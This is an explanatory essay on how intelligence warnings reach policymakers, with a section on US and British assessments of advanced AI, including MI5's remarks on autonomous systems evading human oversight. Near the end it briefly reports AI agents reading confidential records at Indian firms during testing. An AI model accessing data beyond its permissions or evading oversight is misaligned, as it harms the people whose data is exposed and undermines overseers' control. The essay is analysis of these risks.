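# How intelligence warnings about AI reach policymakers, and why they are heard or ignored

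## How does an intelligence assessment reach a policymaker?

Intelligence agencies gather and analyse information, much of it secret, to warn governments of threats and help them act on what they would otherwise not know. For most of the past century, the warnings were about armies, missiles, coups and terrorists. In the 2020s, agencies in the United States, Britain and allied countries also began to warn about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), while their governments treated AI mainly as a contest for economic and military advantage. Whether officials heed such a warning depends partly on how it reaches them.

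Intelligence assessments are written judgements by government analysts, drawing on secret and open sources, about what is happening or may happen. The analysts are called producers of intelligence, and the officials who use it are called consumers. *What is Intelligence?*, a page from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, lists the consumers named in American law: the president, the National Security Council, the heads of executive departments and agencies, senior military commanders and Congress.

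Warnings about AI mostly concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Some are about what people might do with these models, such as breaking into computer networks. Others are about loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

Many of these warnings come from sources other than intelligence agencies. AI companies publish risk reports on their own products, scientists sign open letters, think tanks write papers, and government testing institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, run experiments on the models. These institutes measure what a model does under test, whereas intelligence analysts more often judge what a foreign state or group intends and can do, and may draw on intercepts and informants that no outside scientist sees. In *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto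 (2019) make a related distinction for warnings about war, between "inside-up" warnings from intelligence analysts and diplomats and "outside-in" warnings from campaign groups and news media. Under that scheme, an AI company's warning is outside-in even if the company has good access to the White House.

### From a question to a reader's desk

The U.S. Intelligence Community's public guide, *How the IC Works*, divides the work into six steps. Officials set priorities. Collectors gather material from human sources, intercepted signals, satellites and published documents. Specialists decode, translate and sort it. Analysts write the assessment, and briefers deliver it. The sixth step, evaluation, goes on throughout and includes feedback from readers.

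More people handle a single sentence than the diagram shows. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who headed the Office of National Estimates at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) from 1952 to 1967, describes one case in *Words of Estimative Probability*. In early 1951 senior American officials feared that the Soviet Union and its satellite states would attack Yugoslavia. The intelligence agencies addressed this in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most formal joint judgement on a single question. The agencies sent in written contributions, from which the office prepared a draft. About twenty specialists on the region worked on it. The Board of National Estimates, of which Kent was a member, presided over a nearly final text, and a committee representing the agencies, chaired by the Director of Central Intelligence, revised and approved it. The State Department's Policy Planning Staff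 read the estimate closely. Its key judgement was that an attack in 1951 "should be considered a serious possibility".

The process has changed less than the names of the offices involved. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*, a senior executive official, a senior military official or the chair of a congressional committee can request an estimate. The National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts and outside experts within ODNI, can also start one. An intelligence officer then writes the terms of reference, which define the questions, assign the drafting and set a schedule. Several analysts from different agencies write the first draft, as the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates* describes, and senior officials from all the agencies negotiate over it, sometimes at length.

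The terms of reference matter because drafters answer the questions they set out. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* notes that estimates cover foreign developments and do not directly compare American capabilities and plans with foreign ones. Estimates therefore leave out much of the subject of AI, because its leading developers are American companies.

Review follows written rules set out in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive that binds all US intelligence agencies. It requires analysts to separate evidence from assumption, explain any change from earlier judgements, and examine alternatives, particularly where an unlikely event would have large effects. Each agency must evaluate its own products against these standards, and ODNI runs periodic reviews across agencies and reports the findings to Congress. An ombuds hears analysts' complaints about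 bias or politicization (shaping intelligence to suit a policy or political interest).

Staff cuts disrupted the coordinating office in 2026. *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June that a senior official was on leave and that staff on loan from other agencies had apparently returned to them. Jay Clayton, who became director in August, wants to return the office to its traditional work of coordinating 18 agencies, according to *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026), which relays *New York Times* reporting. By November he was asking some of the departed staff to come back, according to an NBC News report quoted in *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (Political Wire, 2026). Joint assessments probably suffered in between, but this is an inference, since the reports don't cover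 the assessments themselves.

### The main products

The President's Daily Brief is the most exclusive of them. It began as a checklist that CIA officers made for John F. Kennedy in June 1961, and it took its present name under Lyndon Johnson in December 1964. The former CIA officer David Priess traces its readership in Engelsberg Ideas' *The US President's daily dose of intelligence*. Richard Nixon at one point limited formal distribution to himself and Henry Kissinger. By the end of Barack Obama's presidency, more than 50 people received it, in three versions, and only the president and ten others saw the fullest one. A narrow list protects secrets, but it can leave senior officials uninformed. Within months, Kennedy had added his secretaries of state and defense to the list because he kept questioning them about items they had never seen. When someone says that "the government" knew of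 a danger, only a few people may have known.

A National Intelligence Estimate is more detailed and takes longer to produce. The Annual Threat Assessment, the intelligence agencies' report to Congress, is unclassified, so outsiders can track its coverage of AI from year to year, but they can't see what the classified versions add.

In Britain, the Joint Intelligence Committee in the Cabinet Office agrees assessments for ministers. Its members include the heads of the intelligence agencies and senior officials from departments such as the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence, so people responsible for policy are present when the committee agrees a judgement. The Joint Intelligence Organisation supports the committee and houses the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA). The PHIA leads a profession of over 1,700 analysts across government and sets its standards.

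### Strategic warning, tactical warning and the words for odds

A strategic warning gives notice of a broad or developing danger early enough to change policy. A tactical warning concerns a specific, imminent event and includes detail on who, what, where or when. The Yugoslav estimate was strategic, whereas a report that certain divisions would cross the border on a certain night would have been tactical. With AI, a judgement that people may lose control of future systems is strategic, and a report that a particular group is about to use a model against a particular power grid is tactical. Officials can act on a tactical warning immediately, while a strategic warning gives them more time but depends much more on estimates, and therefore on the words analysts use to express them.

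Those words failed in 1951. A few days after the Yugoslav estimate appeared, the chairman of the Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds lay behind "serious possibility". Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was jolted, having taken the phrase to mean something much lower. Kent then asked the other members of the board, who had all agreed to the wording, and found that their odds ran from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20. So the board had misled its reader without having agreed on anything itself. (The attack never came, which does not settle whose odds were best.)

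Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to standardize the vocabulary. They first attached numbers to eleven phrases, decided that the distinctions were absurdly fine, and started again by dividing the numerical scale into five bands. Colleagues whom Kent called "poets" objected that the chart gave language a bogus precision, and that plenty of readers were poets too and would miss the intended meaning. Kent admitted the second point but deplored it. David Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* gives both sides some support, since it found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement on other expressions.

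Both governments have since adopted the mathematicians' approach, at least on paper. They use estimative language, which is a set of standard words that stand for ranges of probability. The American scale is in ODNI's directive and the British one is in PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| US term (ODNI) | US range | British term (PHIA) | British range |
|---|---|---|---|
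| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
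| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to under 100% |

An American analyst may call a 40% chance "unlikely", while a British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility". A hurried reader may take "unlikely" to mean "no". Kent worried about this misreading and told readers that "unlikely" on the CIA chart still meant about one chance in four, which is too high to ignore if the event would be a catastrophe.

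Kent also wanted to reserve the word "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, as a signal to make contingency plans. He thought readers would stop noticing the word if they saw it applied to too many trivial events. His first rule was never to modify the word, so the phrase "realistic possibility" breaks it.

Both countries deal with thin evidence through a second measure, confidence, which describes how well supported a judgement is, not how likely the event is. British analysts rate it high, moderate or low based on the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. The US directive forbids analysts to state a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. An analyst could properly call an AI danger likely but have low confidence in that judgement because the technology changes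 so quickly, and an official who wanted to wait could quote only the low confidence.

### How close should analysts stand to policy?

Intelligence professionals have argued since 1949 about how much analysts and policy officials should talk to each other. Kent's *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy*, published that year, argued for distance between them. Kent had resigned from the State Department in 1946 after it scattered its research staff among the regional policy bureaus. He thought good administration could solve some of the problems of working directly under policy officials, such as being asked trivial questions, but he saw no cure for the pull towards what the boss hoped or feared. He therefore wanted analysts to work in a separate organisation and seek guidance from officials by every available means. As Davis points out in *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*, Kent even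 thought that too much distance was a greater danger than too little, and called ignored intelligence "useless".

Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who had briefly run a branch of analysts at the CIA's predecessor, attacked Kent's book in a review. Kendall thought that analysts were obsessed with prediction and treated the course of events as already fixed. He wanted them to tell elected leaders which factors would decide an outcome and how the United States could influence them. He also objected that Kent's researchers had to stop at the three-mile limit of American waters, even when the subject they were following continued inside the United States. Intelligence work on AI seems to face the same problem today.

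War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* treats Kent and Kendall as the opposing sides of the postwar argument. Davis, who served under Kent at the CIA, doubts that there was much of a debate, because few people sided with Kendall at the time and Kent never answered his review. The argument mattered more later. During the 1960s and 1970s most CIA analysts preferred to keep their distance from policymakers, and Kent came to warn that those who spent time with policy officials would "begin to serve power rather than truth". Robert Gates, who ran CIA analysis from 1982 to 1986, took the opposite view. He had worked on the National Security Council staff and complained that analysts understood every government in the world except their own. He insisted that every assessment should spell out what its judgements implied for US policy. In a course that Davis taught, experienced analysts regularly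 invoked Kent's name to resist Gates's approach.

Kendall was guarding against irrelevance and Kent against flattery, and both are real failures. The current US directive requires analysts to avoid both. They must address what matters to their readers, but must not shape a judgement to favour a policy. These rules are harder to follow when one person is in charge of both intelligence and policy. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Clayton took charge of AI policy at the White House while still director of national intelligence. Kendall might have welcomed the shorter path from warning to decision, but Kent would have asked who would tell the director that the policy was wrong.

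### Five steps of being heard

"Hearing" a warning can mean several things. Meyer (2020) observes in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* that many experts are satisfied to be heard and understood and do not press for their advice to be accepted, prioritised and acted upon. In *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) distinguish warnings that officials ignore from those they disbelieve or fail to act on. These distinctions suggest five steps: an official receives a warning, reads it, believes it, gives it priority and acts on it.

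Policymakers receive an assessment only if they are on its distribution list. Johnson, as vice president, never received Kennedy's checklist; when a CIA officer asked to add him, the answer was "Under no circumstances". Policymakers who do receive an assessment may not read it or listen to a briefing on it. A former intelligence official who briefed Donald Trump told The Cipher Brief, for *Donald Trump and the President's Daily Brief*, that the president took oral briefings two or three times a week but "didn't read". George Shultz, as Nixon's budget director, asked the CIA to stop sending him the brief because he found nothing in it useful.

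Belief is harder to observe, and an official can believe something the analyst did not mean. The chairman of the Policy Planning Staff read the Yugoslav estimate very carefully but took it as a much milder warning than Kent had intended. Even a warning that an official understands and believes must compete for priority. Meyer points out that decision-makers receive warnings from all sides, usually tied to requests for money, and learn to look for what the people giving them stand to gain.

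The last step is action, which means the government changes what it does because of the warning. The action may still fail or come too late. Writers on the subject use the term "warning-response gap" for the failure to act on a warning in time, and they disagree about its causes. Inaction is not always a mistake, since some warnings are false alarms.

The evidence differs from step to step. Distribution lists and briefing schedules can show that an official received a warning, and sometimes that they read it. The only evidence of belief is usually what officials said in public or in later memoirs. Budgets and orders show what officials prioritized and did, but an order that follows a warning may have had another cause. Finding out where a warning stopped still matters for accountability. King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019) reports Meyer's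 argument that the public can hold officials to account for rejecting a warning if it came from a trustworthy and authoritative source. That charge is fair if the official read the warning, but much weaker if they never received it.

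## What have intelligence agencies said about the risks of advanced AI?

In their public reports, American intelligence agencies have described AI mainly as a tool that rival states, above all China, will use against the United States. Their annual reports to Congress come closest to discussing loss of control of AI in two sentences from March 2026, neither of which includes an estimate of how likely it is. British agencies have made more precise forecasts, mostly about hacking, and the head of MI5 has spoken openly about AI systems evading human control. These are only the unclassified statements, and analysts may have told presidents and ministers much more in secret.

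### The American assessments, 2023 to 2026

The agencies have to fit every threat to the country into the few dozen pages of the Annual Threat Assessment, so the space each one gets is a rough measure of its priority. They concentrate on the coming year, which puts slow dangers at a disadvantage but doesn't exclude them. For example, ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) projects foreign missile numbers to 2035.

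Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, presented the US intelligence community's 2023 Annual Threat Assessment to the Senate. In its section on technology, analysts named AI in only one sentence, together with biotechnology. They wrote that these technologies were spreading too fast for companies and governments to shape norms, protect privacy and "prevent dangerous outcomes", but did not say what those outcomes were. They also wrote that the combination of powerful computers, big data and machine learning could have "broad yet unidentified consequences".

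ODNI's *2024 intelligence community annual threat assessment* (2024) described AI as moving "into its industrial age" and expected huge economic effects along with "unintended consequences" such as deepfakes, misinformation, computer viruses made by AI and new chemical weapons. It reported that Russia was making deepfakes and working on ones that could fool experts. A separate section judged it likely that governments would use generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or sound, against their critics abroad. Much of the remaining text was about China's commercial strengths, including a passage on drug discovery.

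The 2023 sentence about norms returned in a milder form. It now described the task of shaping norms on civil liberties, privacy and ethics as "challenging" for companies and governments, and no longer mentioned dangerous outcomes. The significance of this change is easy to overstate, since actual dangers appeared a few lines later.

Officials were more specific when they testified about the 2024 report. Christopher Wray, then FBI director, told senators that if Chinese hackers powered their work with stolen American AI, "force multiplier" would "sound like an understatement", according to CyberScoop's *Intelligence officials warn pace of innovation in AI threatens US* (2024). A week earlier, authorities in California had arrested a Chinese national accused of stealing AI material from Google. William Burns, then CIA director, described groups in the Arabian Peninsula that had used AI to make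 videos meant to inspire lone attackers, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026).

The 2025 edition of ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* had no chapter on technology. The agencies arranged threats "by actor or perpetrator", starting with drug traffickers and terrorists and moving on to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A report organized this way has no place for an accident with an AI system, because an accident has no attacker.

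Analysts discussed AI mostly in relation to China. They judged that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to replace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. They thought its army "probably" planned to use large language models for deception, fake news and impersonation, and to support attack networks. They also expected China to use AI in covert influence campaigns. In 2024, pro-China accounts used AI-generated news anchors to stir up arguments about drugs, immigration and abortion.

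The 2026 edition added a technology chapter, with one section on AI and another on quantum computing. The table compares the main passage on AI in each edition, with approximate word counts.

| Edition | Length | Dangers named | Source of the danger | Probability words | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | One sentence, 30 words | Unspecified "dangerous outcomes" | Speed of the technology | "Likely", for breakthroughs from combined technologies | None |
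| 2024 | 200 words | Deepfakes, misinformation, AI-made viruses, chemical weapons | The technology and rivals | None for these dangers; "likely" for repression abroad, in a separate section | "Next several years", for repression only |
| 2025 | 115 words | Chinese leadership, mass surveillance, intelligent weapons, fake news, network attacks | A rival, China | "Almost certainly" for China's strategy; "probably" for its army's plans | 2030 |
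| 2026 | 370 words | Rivals' progress, risks of AI autonomy | Mainly rivals; the technology in two sentences | None | "Coming years"; 2030 for China's aim |

The passage roughly tripled in length between 2025 and 2026 but became vaguer about the dangers. It omits AI-made viruses and chemical weapons, which the analysts had listed in 2024, and the 2026 sections on cyber threats and weapons of mass destruction don't mention AI. Disinformation is also missing, as Defense One points out, although in the same week the European Union's foreign policy chief said AI had "taken cognitive warfare to the next level". Political pressure could explain why disinformation was left out, but it seems less likely to explain the omission of chemical weapons.

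In 2026 the agencies did not include AI among their top concerns for the American homeland, which were organised crime, drug trafficking, migration, Islamist ideology and terrorism, competition between major powers, and weapons of mass destruction. Defense One's headline overstates AI's place by calling it a "top global threat", but the article more carefully describes it as a factor across the other threats.

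### Two sentences on control

The 2026 passage opens by defining AI and noting worldwide interest in it. The analysts then insist that people must stay in control of both "the machines" and "how AI is used". The next two sentences cover the first-mover advantage that the United States gains from leading the field, and then the progress of other powers.

The next bullet point covers the uses of AI. Armed forces have used it in recent wars to help with targeting and to speed up decisions. It could also help design weapons, shape cyber operations and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous, and intelligence analysts can use it to work through immense datasets. The bullet point ends with the second of the passage's two sentences on control, in which the analysts called for careful engineering to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before anyone deploys such applications widely. The rest of the passage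 is about advanced chips and China, "the most capable competitor", which aims to take over as global leader by 2030. The two sentences on control make up 42 of the passage's roughly 370 words.

The first of them is advice rather than an intelligence judgement, which would specify who might lose control of which systems, how likely that was, and what early signs to look for. The sentence also combines two problems that governments would need different measures to address. Keeping control of "the machines" suggests systems that people might be unable to stop, while controlling "how AI is used" suggests people misusing systems that work as intended.

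The sentence on autonomy refers back only to military and intelligence applications, so the analysts may have been thinking of a drone that selects its own targets, which armies have argued about for years. The passage doesn't show whether they had in mind the different problem of a frontier model that its own developers can't correct.

The same passage gives officials plenty of usable detail on competition with China. It names China as a rival, gives a date, identifies a bottleneck in chip manufacturing, and lists China's strengths as talent, data, government money and foreign partnerships. But an official could read and believe the whole passage and still not know what to do about control.

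The analysts could have described loss of control concretely and with caveats, even if they considered it hypothetical, because they described quantum computing that way in the next section. That section is about a machine that nobody has built yet. They explained what it would do (break current encryption), what it would expose (financial, medical and government records) and how to defend against it (encryption that resists it). They also admitted that the timing was unclear and listed the technical obstacles that made it so.

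The AI passage also contains none of the standard words for probability, though the agencies committed themselves elsewhere in the report, for instance by judging that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027. In 2025 the agencies wrote that China "almost certainly" had a strategy to lead in AI by 2030. In 2026 they wrote, without a qualifier, that it aims to do so. ODNI's standards require analysts to explain changes from earlier judgements, but the public text does not explain this one. An editor may have cut the qualifier just to shorten the sentence.

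ODNI wrote at the start of the technology chapter that AI and quantum computing create new risks that "require serious analysis and mitigation from the outset". The published pages contain very little of that analysis for AI.

Tulsi Gabbard, director of national intelligence when the report came out, gave senators a more concrete example in person, which involved people using AI for an old crime. Defense One reports that she described a data-extortion operation in August 2025 in which the perpetrators used "an AI tool" against governments, health services, emergency services and religious institutions.

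### Britain's forecasts

British agencies have attached probabilities to their warnings more consistently. A government paper published in October 2023 said that in the period to 2025 generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones, though it would sharply increase the speed and scale of some. In January 2024 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ that helps protect British networks, forecast that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years.

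In May 2025, the NCSC published a successor, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. It draws on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and open sources. It uses PHIA's standard terms for likelihood throughout, so readers can convert each judgement into a rough probability.

| Judgement by the NCSC, May 2025 | Term | PHIA range |
|---|---|---|
| AI will keep making parts of cyber intrusion more effective, so that threats become more frequent and intense | Almost certainly | About 95% or more |
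| AI-enabled tools will give more states and other groups the means to break into networks | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Capable open-source models make it easier to build similar models and tools | Likely | About 55–75% |
| Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lag or stay the same | Realistic possibility | About 40% to under 50% |
| Someone will develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
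| Everyone will have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 | Remote chance | Up to about 5% |

These judgements rest on how quickly attackers can exploit a flaw after a software company announces it. The owners of the affected systems have to install the fix first, and the time they had to do so had already shrunk to days. The analysts thought AI would almost certainly shrink it further. AI would also make skilled attackers better at finding "zero-days", flaws that nobody has fixed and that the defenders probably don't know about. Defenders can use AI too, but there was only a remote chance that all of them would have it by 2027, so the analysts concluded that a divide would almost certainly open between systems that kept pace and a large number that did not.

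They also criticised the industry, writing that developers rushing to release a leading model might put speed ahead of security. The American passages contain no such warning about companies' conduct.

The analysts called automated attacks "unlikely" and added that skilled attackers would have to stay involved. A hurried official could take this as reassurance, the misreading that worried Kent, but the term allows a probability of up to about one in three. The analysts also noted at the start that technical surprise was "likely", meaning more probable than not.

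The evidence so far fits these forecasts but doesn't confirm them. In May 2025 the NCSC judged that attackers were "almost certainly already" using AI to scout victims, look for flaws, trick people into giving access, write basic malware and process stolen data. That matches the forecast of January 2024, but the NCSC also made that forecast, and its later judgement is itself an estimate, published without a count of attacks. The extortion case that Gabbard described happened three months after the second assessment and fits it too, although a single case can't confirm a trend.

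Much of the rest is hard to check. "More effective and efficient" has no baseline, and the judgement about critical systems depends on what defenders do. The forecast on automation is the easiest to prove wrong, since one clear example would count against it, but the period it covers has not ended.

In all of these judgements, AI is either a tool for attackers or a target. Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, went further in an October 2025 speech, describing possible future risks from autonomous AI systems that might evade human oversight and control. He said he was not forecasting a Hollywood film scenario, and presented the risks as something for MI5, GCHQ and the AI Security Institute to think about now. He named the danger more plainly than the American analysts did five months later. Still, saying that agencies are thinking about a problem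 falls short of assessing it, and McCallum did not estimate how likely it was.

### The director's remarks in October 2026

In June, after the March assessment, the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint statement on AI. IANS's *Trump Intelligence nominee puts China's economic challenge, AI in focus* (2026) reports that in July Jay Clayton, then the nominee for director of national intelligence, argued that economic security was inseparable from national security and that the agencies had to focus more on China's economic challenge, AI and other new technologies.

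Clayton's fullest public remarks came in an interview with the business channel CNBC on 16 October. According to EconoTimes' *Jay Clayton Says AI Amplifies Risks to U.S. Digital Infrastructure* (2026), Clayton said that AI magnifies existing cybersecurity risks in the digital systems behind public services, national defence and global communications. Clayton also called commercial and state-sponsored espionage "realities" and urged companies and agencies to stay vigilant.

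Clayton was responding to a criminal case in which prosecutors allege that a former OpenAI employee, a Saudi national, put a recording device in a conference room that an OpenAI executive used. He saw the case as a sign of efforts to catch up with or overtake the American lead in AI. But the charge concerns only the interception of conversations, and EconoTimes notes that prosecutors have not charged the man with espionage. The director was interpreting a case that no court had decided, so his view should not be mistaken for a finding by the intelligence agencies.

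Wray had made much the same point in 2024. Both warnings are about theft of the model, and both imply that the remedy is to guard it better. Theft is a serious concern, but relying on better security assumes that the model is safe as long as it stays in American hands, which is the first thing someone worried about loss of control would question.

It is also unclear in which capacity Clayton was speaking, because he had taken on the White House AI role twelve days earlier. NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that Clayton's White House group, the "Super Intelligence Force", would "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". The group also works on risk. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) describes it as focused on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly,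 and Clayton told CNBC that it had set up subcommittees on critical infrastructure, on reporting and response, and on law enforcement and responsibility. A listener could not tell whether his remark about magnified risks summarized analysts' conclusions, stated the administration's position, or did both.

### A sober verdict or a gap?

In *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, the journalist Ken Klippenstein (2026) treats the agencies' restraint as their judgment of the risk. He argues that everyone else in the debate has something to sell. The press is selling stories of extinction, Trump is selling a new cold war with China, and technologists profit from the attention their warnings attract. The spy agencies, although "far from immune to threat inflation", do not repeat the alarm. They think AI magnifies existing threats, and Klippenstein thinks this is basically right.

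This argument has some merit. Agencies have reasons to exaggerate, since threats bring them money and attention, so their restraint is some evidence for it. The documents also support the word "magnifies" where they cover misuse. The NCSC expected AI to improve attackers' existing techniques and produce little that was wholly new, and Clayton used almost the same language as Klippenstein a month later.

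Klippenstein writes that AI "simply" magnifies threats, but the agencies' own examples make that word hard to accept, because an old threat can still become far worse. States have had chemical weapons for more than a century, and in 2024 American analysts told Congress that AI might lead to new ones.

The argument is weaker still on loss of control, because the agencies have published no verdict on it. When analysts find that a danger is small, they can and do say so. In 2026 they wrote that China was not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027. In 2024 ODNI reported that most agencies thought it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary had caused the mysterious illnesses among American personnel that began in Cuba. The pages on AI include no such finding about loss of control. They do include a statement that human control is essential, which would be odd if the analysts had examined the danger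 and dismissed it.

The omission may instead be a gap in the analysis, a reading that fits the published text better. The agencies focus on the coming year and on foreign threats, and in 2025 they sorted everything by perpetrator. Loss of control over AI may take longer than a year, may begin in an American company and may have no perpetrator, so analysts could have missed it without anyone deciding to leave it out.

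This too is an inference, because a secret assessment with odds, scenarios and dissents could exist. ODNI's foreword offers policymakers more information "in a classified setting". If there is such an assessment, the gap is in what the public can read. Officials who never see it have, like the public, only the two sentences from March 2026 to go on. Depending on whether they want to act on loss of control, people can quote the line about keeping control of the machines or point out that the agencies gave no odds.

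Events have since made the omission more awkward. In October 2026 EconoTimes reported that AI agents had read confidential records at Indian firms during testing. The firms had not noticed, and the case became known because the model providers disclosed it. Unauthorised access to confidential records is an old threat, so in one sense the case supports the view that AI magnifies existing threats. But it happened during a test, which makes it hard to place in a report that sorts dangers by perpetrator.

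## Why do correct warnings often fail to produce action?

Officials have failed to act even on warnings far more exact than anything intelligence agencies have published about AI. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American analysts concluded that an invasion was likely and identified roughly when it would start and what forms it might take. The CIA director flew to Moscow to deliver a warning in person, and the US government declassified intelligence at a pace it had rarely matched. Yet governments waited until Russian troops had crossed the border to impose their most serious sanctions and greatly increase arms deliveries to Ukraine. A former Defense Intelligence Agency officer, writing in The Cipher Brief, calls this recurring pattern the "Warning Paradox".

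Scholars disagree about why correct warnings often fail to produce action. Some blame flaws in the evidence, and others blame the people who receive it. Sometimes an official also understands a correct warning but has good reason to set it aside.

### Lost in the noise

The classic explanation comes from Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), a study of the Japanese attack in December 1941. Wohlstetter found that the relevant intelligence was scattered across several American agencies and that nobody at the centre had put it together. Bureaucracy delayed some of it, and secrecy rules kept some from people who needed it. Many signals pointed elsewhere, for instance to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. Wohlstetter called this mass of incomplete and conflicting material "noise". The signals that mattered were easy to pick out after the attack, but beforehand they looked much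 like the rest.

Expectations made the warnings before Pearl Harbor harder to recognize. According to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, earlier signs of an attack had come to nothing, which made the United States less alert, and American planners found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win. In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling called this "a poverty of expectations", meaning a habit of watching a few familiar dangers instead of the likely ones.

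This explanation fits the summer of 2001 fairly well. On 6 August, President George W. Bush's daily intelligence brief included an item headed "Bin Laden Determined to Strike in US", one of many reports on the terrorist group al-Qaeda that year. *Warnings Unheeded, Again* (Dahl, 2020) points out that none of the warnings that spring and summer referred to the plot that became the attacks of 11 September. The August item was a strategic warning with little tactical detail. It mentioned activity consistent with preparations for hijacking, but gave no date, flight or names of hijackers.

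Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Americans had concluded that it would invade and told everyone, but several allies still didn't believe them, so noise can't explain the failure. French and German officials doubted that Russia would launch a full invasion, and Ukraine's own leaders played down the danger in public for weeks. The chief of the French defence staff, Thierry Burkhard, later conceded that the Americans had been right. French analysts had thought that conquering Ukraine would damage Russia so badly that it would choose another course.

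The allies could see the troops on the border as well as the Americans could, so the dispute was mainly about what losses the Russian leadership was willing to accept. More satellite pictures would probably not have changed the allies' minds. The French made much the same mistake as the American planners of 1941, who had also judged an enemy's intentions by what seemed sensible to themselves.

### Heard and dismissed

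The American political scientist Richard Betts thought that when warnings fail, the warning itself is usually correct. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978) attributes the major failures primarily to the psychology of leaders, who often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it, and much less to analysts who missed the relevant data. Leaders are also short of time. Betts had served briefly as a junior member of the National Security Council staff, and even in that job he never had time to read all the intelligence relevant to his work.

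Betts also argues that no reorganisation can abolish such failures, because fixing one tends to cause another. In 1974, American officials misjudged a crisis in Cyprus partly because they paid attention to the latest raw reports instead of finished analysis. A year earlier, before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in the October War, people made the opposite mistake. They disregarded signs of an attack because finished analysis had played down the chance of war. A rule of always trusting finished analysis would have helped in the first case and done harm in the second.

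Israel's response to the October War supports the same conclusion. Reformers proposed a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister, a stronger research department in the foreign ministry and a central evaluation unit. The United States already had, or had recently had, a counterpart to each, yet it had also failed to foresee the war. E-International Relations compares the history of American intelligence reform to whack-a-mole, because each repair seems to expose a new weakness.

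Betts's argument that failure is inevitable rules out only a system that never fails. Hospitals, for example, will always make some fatal errors, but they can make fewer of them. The argument doesn't establish how often a given system must fail, which matters more to anyone trying to improve one.

### Specific warnings and receptive officials

Erik Dahl of the Naval Postgraduate School is more hopeful. His book *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* compares attacks that succeeded with attacks that intelligence helped to prevent. When attacks were prevented, the intelligence was precise and tactical, and decision-makers were willing to listen to it and act. Dahl rejects the popular view that analysts mostly need more imagination or a better way to "connect the dots".

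Broad strategic warnings led to little action on their own. Before September 2001, the White House counterterrorism adviser, Richard Clarke, had warned officials about al-Qaeda, and several commissions had warned of terrorist attacks inside the United States. Agencies and think tanks had run exercises in which terrorists used aircraft as bombs. Dahl thinks such warnings don't give leaders enough guidance to act, since they arrive alongside many others. In January 2019, for instance, the director of national intelligence warned Congress about a pandemic, cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and environmental change in the same testimony. A leader who took all of these warnings seriously would still not know which threat to address first.

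Dahl defines his second condition, receptivity, as a willingness to listen to intelligence and act on it, so it is close to a truism that officials who lack it don't act. To test the idea, a researcher would have to measure receptivity before the warning arrives, for example by checking whether an official had asked for analysis of the subject or regularly met the analysts who covered it.

The condition about precise intelligence has a different drawback, because precision usually comes late. *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats* (Meyer, 2016) notes that a reliable judgement six months before an attack would leave governments with the most options but is very hard to make. A few hours before the attack, the judgement is much easier, but most of the options have gone. Schelling, quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), observes that people tend to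 wait until they feel certain that the moment for action has come, and by then they have usually missed it. If a danger is new, as loss of control of an AI system would be, there may be no precise warning until the event has begun.

Dahl's theory does not easily explain the American government's weak response in 2022. The warning was specific and early, and senior officials believed it enough to stake their credibility on it in public. If both of Dahl's conditions held, the weak response needs another explanation. The former officer in The Cipher Brief blames a gap in responsibility. He says analysts are responsible for warning and officials for deciding, but no named person is responsible for turning a warning into a decision.

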